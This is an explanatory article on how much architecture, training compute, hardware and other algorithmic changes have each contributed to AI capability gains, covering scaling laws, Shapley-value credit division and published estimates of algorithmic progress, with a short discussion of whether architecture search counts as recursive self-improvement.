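# How much architecture, hardware and other algorithms contribute to AI capability gains, and whether architecture search is a form of self-improvement

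## What is being compared, and how a gain is divided among causes

Artificial intelligence has advanced quickly since about 2012. Over the same period, developers trained neural networks with more computation, better chips, better data and better training methods. They also changed the networks' architecture, which is the fixed structure of layers, connections and operations, as distinct from the numerical weights that a network learns. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress comes from architecture. They also disagree about whether architecture search, in which a program proposes architectures, tests them and uses the results to propose more, gives AI a separate way to improve itself or is one more case of learning.

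### The parts of a training run

*Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix sources of training text, trained language models with about one billion parameters, or weights. The models are transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, introduced in 2017. A transformer's central operation, attention, uses all the earlier text at once to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Before transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it.

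The architecture of the *Olmix* model has 16 layers, each 2,048 numbers wide and with 16 parallel attention operations. Its training recipe covers the training choices other than architecture and data. Each step uses a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, is 0.0018, with a warm-up at the start and a decay afterwards. The data are texts from a mixture of domains. The hardware is 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

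Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, a single step of the *Olmix* run takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Total compute varies widely between runs. The seven-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main training stage, which took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual design changes on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. A full run at that size takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, an eighth of one *Olmix* step.

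Hardware progress means more operations per dollar, per chip or per watt, but training compute can grow without it. For example, *Olmix* could have doubled its compute by renting 64 of the same chips for the same time.

Some changes do not fit neatly under one heading. A mixture of experts is an architecture that uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it works well only if the training recipe keeps the load balanced among its parts. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is outside the network but changes the network's input and the size of the vocabulary it must handle. It also affects measurement, because prediction error per token is not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Gundlach and colleagues count both as algorithmic improvements but could not test either cleanly at small scale. They use a figure from the literature for mixtures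 of experts, a training gain of at most about 2×, and leave tokenizers out of their main totals.

Number formats are even harder to assign to one cause. A chip that supports 8-bit numbers can do more operations per second on them than on 16-bit numbers, but the speedup is usable only if the recipe tolerates the rounding. The gain therefore comes partly from hardware and partly from the recipe. A study that counts only FLOP will miss it, because the number of operations stays the same. Such a study will also miss the gain from FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that saves time and energy but no FLOP.

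Published studies rarely measure architecture's contribution separately. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" to include architecture, training recipe and the balance between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed capability, and their method cannot separate better data from better use of data. *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, also groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. A figure for algorithmic progress therefore includes more than the effect of architecture.

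### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a new network design with a bigger budget, researchers need a common unit, and most use training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting measure the compute-equivalent gain. The paper studies techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the procedure suits any change. Researchers train one model without the change and another with it, each using compute C. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unchanged method would need to match the second model's performance. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

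One can also measure a gain by fixing a level of performance and comparing the compute each method needs to reach it. The usual performance measure for language models is loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next; lower is better. If method A needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and method B needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from B over A is 4×. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. If the gain is still 4× at 10²⁰ FLOP, a developer who uses that much compute with method B has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the amount method A would need to reach the same loss.

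The number depends heavily on the task. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900× on instruction following, more than 130× on some other language benchmarks and none on many more. The number also depends on the performance target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out that an old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods look only slightly better, but the old method may be unable to reach a hard target with almost any amount of compute. They show that choosing a different target could change one well-known estimate of the pace of progress in image classification by around a factor of ten.

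Effective compute also doesn't distinguish between reaching existing capabilities with less compute and going beyond them, as Anson Ho describes in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and reaches a given capability with much less compute. This counts as a large gain in effective compute, but distillation does not let a developer exceed existing capabilities by spending the largest budget again.

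### Scaling laws and gains that grow

Whether a 4× gain at one budget remains 4× at another depends on how each method's loss falls as compute rises. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors due to finite numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues quote (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of about 2.58. Of this, 1.69 is irreducible, 0.35 comes from the model's limited size and 0.54 from its limited data. Training it would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

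If developers always divide their compute well between parameters and tokens, the formula simplifies so that the reducible loss, L − E, is inversely proportional to C raised to a fixed exponent. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss. For their LSTM, the exponent was 0.067, so the same increase removes about 14%.

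A small difference in exponents has a large effect over a wide range of compute. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.075. One improvement keeps that exponent and cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at every scale. Another raises the exponent to 0.10 and also gives a 4× gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. With the second improvement, the compute needed to reach a given loss grows as the 0.75 power (0.075/0.10) of what the old method needs. Its gain therefore grows as the 0.25 power of the old method's compute, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase.

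| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain from constant multiplier | Compute then needed | Gain from steeper exponent | Compute then needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 4× | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.4× | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 10¹⁶ | 4× | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4× | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10²⁰ | 4× | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 40× | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²⁴ | 4× | 2.5 × 10²³ | 400× | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

A change whose gain varies with compute in this way is a scale-dependent improvement, and Gundlach and colleagues find that the move from LSTM to transformer was one. At the smallest budget in the table, the steeper method is worse than the old one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a similar result with real networks, an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature vision transformer did not perform well when limited to the compute of a 1989 convolutional network.

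Scale dependence also complicates measuring a rate of progress. If a developer adopts the steeper method and then only raises the compute budget, the measured gain over the old method climbs from 4× to 400× without any new invention. The gain measured against the steeper method itself stays at 1×. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute and use "multiplier" only for its value at one stated budget.

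### Dividing the credit

Suppose that over some period training compute grows 1,000× and better algorithms give a further 10×, so effective compute grows 10,000×. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the gain can be divided on a log scale. In base 10, compute contributes 3 and algorithms contribute 1 out of a total of 4, which gives shares of 75% and 25%. This treats every tenfold increase as equal, which is sensible when each one removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. Each share depends on both factors. If compute had grown only 10×, the same algorithmic improvement would have accounted for 50% of the gain. The share due to algorithms can therefore fall even when algorithms improve steadily.

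The calculation assumes that the algorithmic gain is 10× regardless of what else has changed, which is often untrue. Gundlach and colleagues measured four design and training changes that followed the original transformer, one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 3.55×. When they compared a transformer that had all four changes with one that had none, the gain was only 1.33×. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run far worse than a Model T did because the parts do not fit together, so removing parts one at a time overstates what each is worth.

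Causes can also reinforce each other, and then the credit each receives depends on the order in which they are counted. For example, a model might have a loss of 4.0, which more compute alone would lower to 3.6, a new architecture alone to 3.8, and both together to 3.0. The separate falls add up to 0.6, and the other 0.4 of the total fall appears only when both changes are present. The architecture is therefore credited with a fall of 0.2 if it is counted first and 0.6 if it is counted second, with compute credited for the rest.

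| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then architecture | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Architecture, then compute | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of both orders | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint product among the people who made it. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines it by putting the players in random order and giving each the expected amount he adds to those before him. Erdil and Besiroglu apply it to three causes (compute, data and algorithms), so the average is over six orders.

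One of Shapley's own examples shows how to divide credit among causes that are worthless apart. One player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, but a single glove is worth nothing, so each player gets 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove joins the game, the left glove's owner gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each, because either right glove can now complete the pair. By the same arithmetic, if two interchangeable architectures could each have turned extra compute into capability, two thirds of the credit would go to compute.

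Averaging treats the orders equally, but it is still a convention. In the example with losses, architecture's share could be anything from 20% to 60%, and no experiment would show that 40% is the true figure. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without the new architecture needs the 3.6, not the average. A Shapley share may also differ from a logarithmic one, because here it divides a fall in loss rather than a rise in effective compute. Ho and colleagues face the problem of dividing credit in practice. They warn that their estimate for the transformer may be too low if the transformer also made it worthwhile to use more compute, because some of its benefit would then be counted under scaling.

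### Architecture search and recursive self-improvement

A widely used scheme from the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can propose. The search method ("search strategy" in the survey) decides which to try next. Candidate evaluation estimates how well each would perform, most simply by training it and testing it on data not used in training.

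A search based on the *Olmix* model might allow 8, 16 or 32 layers, three widths and three types of attention, which makes 27 candidates. The search method could pick among them at random or make small changes to the best ones so far. Fully training all 27 would take at least 27 runs, and real search spaces are often exponentially large, so researchers look for evaluations that need less compute. For instance, they may stop training early and extrapolate the learning curve. In "one-shot" methods, the search method and the evaluation are no longer separate steps, as the later survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) explains.

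Evaluating designs with little compute can mislead a search, because the size of an improvement can depend on scale. A search that tested the two improvements in the scaling table at 10¹² FLOP would choose the constant multiplier and reject the design that is ten times better at 10²⁰. A search also cannot find a design outside its search space, which people usually define beforehand.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements to AI make it, or its successor, better at making further improvements. A program that finds a better image classifier has improved an AI system, but the improvement is recursive only if the result is then used to find more improvements. Ho describes the version that most concerns forecasters: AI systems take over AI research, their research makes them more capable or more numerous, and they then do more research. If progress accelerated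 this way through software alone, with the stock of hardware fixed, it would be a software intelligence explosion. There is dispute over whether architecture search belongs in this process as a separate mechanism or only as one form of learning within it.

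## Statistical estimates from the historical record

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from models that developers have already published. For each model, a researcher needs the release date, the training compute and a score on a test that both old and new models have taken. The last two can be hard to find. Developers often do not disclose training compute, so researchers estimate it from the architecture, the size of the dataset and the number of training passes over it. Comparable scores are a problem because a test can no longer rank newer models once the best ones answer nearly every question correctly.

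In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to turn such data into a rate. One is to fix a score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and draw a line through those models. If a model from 2020 needed 10²³ FLOP and a model from 2022 needed 10²², the compute requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year.

The other way is to fit a formula in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute and with the date. The rate of algorithmic progress then depends on the ratio of the yearly gain at fixed compute to the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If a tenfold increase adds one point to the score and a year of better methods adds half a point, a year is worth half of a tenfold increase on a log scale, again about 3.2×. If a tenfold increase adds only half a point, the same yearly improvement is worth 10×. A moderate error in the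 estimated value of compute therefore produces a large error in the rate. Such errors are hard to avoid because compute budgets have grown as methods have improved, and few people have trained old designs with large amounts of compute.

### Image recognition since 2012

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained most of the models themselves from public code. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, the network EfficientNet-b0 could reach that accuracy with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes over the data and half as many operations per pass. The compute requirement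 had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have become 11 times more efficient.

Hernandez and Brown's estimate is closer to a measurement of architecture than most later ones, because they trained nearly all the networks with the same optimizer and batch size, so the networks differed mainly in structure. They credit the gain to sparser connections, shortcut connections between layers, a normalizing operation inside the network, better-chosen model sizes and architecture search. The last step, from a hand-designed network to EfficientNet, gave a 1.8× gain, about 16% of the total on a log scale. EfficientNet's developers attributed much of its improvement to architecture search.

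The division among these causes is rough because the two researchers ran few experiments that removed one feature at a time. The training recipe also affected the result, since smoothing the learning-rate schedule for the newer networks often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. The baseline is uncertain too. If AlexNet's original developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, they would have reached almost the same accuracy, and the total gain would have been 30×.

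Erdil and Besiroglu had this study in mind when they showed that a different target could change the estimated pace about tenfold. Hernandez and Brown tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. But they used ResNet-50 itself as the baseline for that gain. They did not estimate how much compute AlexNet would have needed to reach the same accuracy, the comparison in which a harder target makes the greatest difference.

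To avoid relying on one target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred published ImageNet models. In it, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow over time. They found that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They then used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another among its sources. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, they attributed 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. From AlexNet to a large vision transformer trained with far more compute, they attributed about 44% each to algorithms and compute, and 12% to additional data. Their summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, rounds the overall division to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

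The 45% attributed to algorithms includes both architecture and training recipe. It leaves out architecture search because Erdil and Besiroglu excluded models that involved it, expecting those models to scale differently.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to language. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard sets of English text and had enough information to use about 231 of them. To measure progress over time, they added the publication date to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

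L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication year and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants p and q set how fast the avoidable errors from limited parameters and limited data, respectively, shrink each year when N and D stay fixed. A better method has the same effect as a larger model or a larger dataset. Effective parameters double every (α/p) ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/q) ln 2 years. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

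The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by predicting the results of models they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version accounts for about 91% of the variation in those results. It sets E, the irreducible loss, to zero because the data could not determine it, and they report that this did not change the halving time in practice.

The paper concludes that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. This means the compute requirement fell by about 3× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×. The preferred version of the model gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and all the versions together give 7.5. An earlier draft of the paper had the same central estimate but a narrower interval, 5 to 14 months.

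Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, or 6 orders of magnitude. On a log scale, compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined gain. Other figures for compute growth change this share little. It would be 62% if compute grew by 7 orders of magnitude, and 56% if compute doubled every six months for nine years, which is about 5.4 orders.

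Compute's share depends much more on the algorithmic figure. If the compute requirement halved only every 22 months, algorithms would have contributed about 30× in nine years, and compute's share would be 80%. If it halved every two months, compute's share would be 27%. The 22,000× is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain that large.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the fall in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is the exponential of the loss. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement to compute (more parameters and more data) and 5–40% to algorithms. The shares depend on which models they compare, as these figures from the draft show, where "RNN" means an early recurrent network.

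| From | To | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 (2021) | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Some of the variation comes from the formula. It has a constant rate of algorithmic improvement, so algorithms contribute little over a period as short as 2018 to 2019, when developers sharply increased the size of their models. The low share in the last row is therefore weak evidence that inventions had become less useful. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate had changed after various dates and found no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared.

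They also estimated the effect of a single architecture, the transformer. They fitted how much lower the avoidable loss was for the 103 transformers in the dataset than for the other 127 models, most of them recurrent networks, and got 4.6%. Achieving the same improvement through scale alone would take about 7.2 times as much compute at a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), and 6.6 times as much at 10²² FLOP. The gain might look larger on long passages, which transformers handle better than recurrent networks, but the researchers did not control for text length.

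On a log scale, the transformer's 7.2× gain is about a fifth of the algorithmic progress since 2014, or nearly two years' worth. It is about 8% of the growth in effective compute, or between 5% and 16% given the interval for the gain. Other architectural changes since 2014 would add to these shares, but the formula does not separate them from changes in recipe and data.

### Differences between laboratories

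The formula assumes that all developers publishing models at the same time have equally good methods, but some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill, who co-authored another estimate of algorithmic progress, objects that this assumption could make the result far too high or far too low.

A regression's estimate of algorithmic progress is too low when better-funded laboratories also have better methods. For example, two laboratories might release models in the same year, with the richer one using 100 times more compute and methods that are 10 times more efficient. Its effective compute is then 1,000 times higher. A regression that includes only the difference in compute attributes the whole advantage to the extra 100×, and so overestimates the effect of compute. If everyone's methods later become 10 times more efficient,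 the regression will measure a gain of only about 4.6×.

The opposite error occurs if the laboratory with less compute has better methods, perhaps because it could not compete without them. With the same numbers, its rival's 100× advantage in compute has the effect of only a 10× advantage. The regression will then understate the effect of compute and measure a later tenfold improvement in methods as 100×. Ho reports that by Whitfill's argument the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, and he calls this potentially devastating for his own paper. If the factor of nine applies to the exponential rate, an eight-month halving time becomes six years.

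### Estimates from many benchmarks

One answer to this problem is to measure the value of compute within a family of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this for a much wider range of abilities than predicting text. It first combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

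They then assumed that capability = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F, and b is the quality of the methods. Only three model families had enough data to estimate k. These were Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

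The estimate depends heavily on the value of k. The rate is 4× a year with the value from LLaMA 2 and 20× with the value from LLaMA 3.1. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

Their other methods give equally scattered results. Estimating k from all models together lowers the rate to 2.7× a year, but they expect this method to overstate the effect of compute, because models with more compute also tend to have newer algorithms. Tracking the models that use compute best, instead of the most capable ones, raises the rate to 9×. Drawing lines through models of similar capability gives a median of 10×, and a simple regression on compute and date gives 20×. The methods that fit a formula assume that the yearly rate is the same at every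 scale of compute. Drawing lines does not require this assumption and gives rates from 2× to 400× a year at different levels of capability, but the researchers had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a laboratory first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much improved methods extend what the leading laboratory can do with a given compute budget. Measuring frontier progress directly would require scaling up the old methods until they matched the new capability, and usually nobody has done this.

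The highest recent estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from an index of benchmarks and draws a line through the most efficient models at each of several capability levels. For 2023 to 2025, the median of these lines is a fall of 16× a year, while an average with subjective weights gives about 60×. The author's forecast for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

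Catch-up can be fast for reasons that do little to advance the frontier. One reason is distillation. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Another is that the first model to reach a capability level may have used compute inefficiently. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

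Catch-up measurements can also miss the largest gains, because they begin only once a capability exists. Hernandez and Brown, whose 44× is a catch-up figure, raised this concern. They suggest that simply scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, might have taken at least 1,000 times more compute to match AlphaGo at Go. To estimate how far the largest training runs had advanced between 2012 and 2018, they multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency and got 7.5 million. Algorithms account for about a fifth of that on a log scale, but Hernandez and Brown thought 25× was more likely to be too low than too high.

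### Comparing the estimates

In 2026, Ho reviewed these studies and others for Epoch AI. Their error bars for pretraining run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Several methods suggest improvements of a few times a year or more, so his personal guess for all stages of training is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says he might give a different number on another day.

| Estimate | Period | Measure of capability | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
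|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | From 2012 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Predicting English text | 3× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× (three model families) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Index of benchmarks | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, for a forecast of 20×) |
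| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 2026 | General judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The later figures are higher, but this does not establish that progress has accelerated. The early studies measured one skill in models that had not been fine-tuned, while the later ones used broad benchmarks on which fine-tuning also raises scores. Developers can also optimize their models for well-known benchmarks, which makes scores rise faster than usefulness. Ho thinks this optimization is a reason to be slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates.

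### What the estimates leave out

Of these figures, only the transformer's 3–46× and the rough division of the 44× gain in image recognition isolate architecture. The figures for language models also include gains from better data. In the draft by Ho and colleagues, most of the algorithmic share came from more efficient use of data and little from more efficient use of parameters. Ho has since described this as weak evidence that architecture mattered less than data, because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

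The estimates also don't fully account for fine-tuning and other training after the main run. The 2024 study excludes this training. The later studies include some of its benefits because they use the scores of finished models, but developers publish little about how much compute it takes. This matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began to appear in late 2024, and in the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after that was one.

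Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on difficult science and mathematics questions, according to the review for Epoch AI. This is a single gain on certain tasks, not a yearly rate. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

Ho has a more basic doubt about the fast estimates. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs. Both are transformers, though DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and handles attention and the positions of words differently. At 10× a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2. The mixture of experts would explain little of this, since Gundlach and colleagues put its training gain at no more than about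 2×. Ho suggests that better data and improvements whose value grows with compute both contributed, but he is not sure that either is large enough to explain the rest. At 2× a year, the bottom of his interval, the later methods would have to be only about 64 times more efficient.

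## Hardware: where the growth in training compute came from

According to Ho and colleagues' figures, training compute accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute for language models from 2014 to 2023. Better hardware provided only part of that increase in training compute, and the rest came from using more chips and running them for longer.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.4× a year since 2010 and attributes most of this growth to higher spending. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates growth of roughly 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

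### One year's growth

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown in the largest training runs since 2018. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical run. Its starting utilization of 40% is the average that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of about 500 systems.

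| Factor | First year | A year later | Growth | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 16,900 | 1.69× | 38% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 92 days | 1.53× | 31% |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.41 × 10¹⁵ | 1.41× | 25% |
| Utilization | 40% | 44% | 1.1× | 7% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.0× | |

The total is close to the 4.17× a year that Epoch AI measured directly. The utilization trend is the least certain of the four. Only 22 models had estimates, and the interval runs from 1.0× to 1.2× a year, so Epoch AI omits utilization from its main breakdown.

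The increase in the number of chips contributed most to the growth in training compute. Google used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) in 2016 for NASv3, an early architecture search, while Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2024 for its language model Llama 3.1 405B, as Rahman notes in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*.

Longer training runs may soon stop adding to compute growth. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stayed constant and the other trends continued, the growth rate in the table would fall from 4.0× to 2.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

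Epoch AI does not list lower-precision arithmetic as a separate factor in its breakdown. Between 2019 and 2025, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers for training. Pilz and colleagues found that the peak speed of leading company-owned supercomputers grew by 2.7× a year in 16-bit arithmetic and by 3.0× a year in the fastest format each system supported. Smaller formats therefore contributed up to about 1.1× a year. Multiplying 3.0× by a 1.4× yearly increase in run length gives 4.2× a year, which matches the measured growth of the largest training runs from 2018 to 2024.

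### How much of the growth is spending

A faster chip often costs more, so even the growth in speed per chip is partly a result of spending. Two supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' data show how large the difference can be. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, and Colossus, built by xAI, was the leader in March 2025.

| | Summit | Colossus | Increase |
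|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 57× |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35× |

Speed rose 7.9× per chip and 2.5× per watt, but only 1.6× per dollar. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 88% of the increase in speed. Comparing these two systems probably understates hardware progress, because government projects like Summit often get larger discounts. Across all the leading systems, speed grew 2.5× a year and hardware cost grew 1.9×. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 1.3× a year, and higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth in speed.

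Chip sales give a similar result. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

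Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5×. Quarterly spending in the same data rose from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, or 16×. Spending therefore accounts for 75% of the growth in computing power sold, though buyers use many of these chips to run finished models rather than to train new ones.

If hardware performance per dollar grows by 1.3× to 1.5× a year, it accounts for about 20–28% of the growth in training compute. Calculating from training costs gives a higher share. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that total training costs, including staff, have grown by 2.4× a year. Since training compute grew by 4.17× a year, compute per dollar grew by about 1.7× a year. That accounts for 39% of the growth, but it includes gains from better utilization. Better hardware therefore probably accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the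 growth.

More recent figures also show spending rising faster than hardware improves. *AI scaling*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, reports that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus had the equivalent of 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI finds slower growth worldwide, where the computing power added each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

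### Hardware progress and algorithmic progress

Gundlach and colleagues compare gains from hardware and algorithms over a decade. Moore's law gives a hardware gain of 32×, while the historical estimate for algorithms is 22,000×.

By Ho and colleagues' figures, effective compute grew by about 10.3 orders of magnitude from 2014 to 2023. If hardware improved at the pace of Moore's law, it gained about 23×, or 1.35 orders of magnitude, over those nine years. Better hardware would then account for roughly 13% of the growth, more chips and longer runs for 45%, and algorithms for 42%. The algorithms' share includes better data and depends on an uncertain estimate of a 22,000× gain.

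For small training runs, hardware may have mattered more than algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old and new designs and estimated an algorithmic gain of only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas cheaper operations benefit small and large runs alike. The largest developers gained far more from algorithms, partly because the transformer's benefit grows with scale.

### How hardware favors some architectures

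Hardware also affects which architectures succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had developed many of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks became dominant only after they could be trained on GPUs, chips originally developed for video games.

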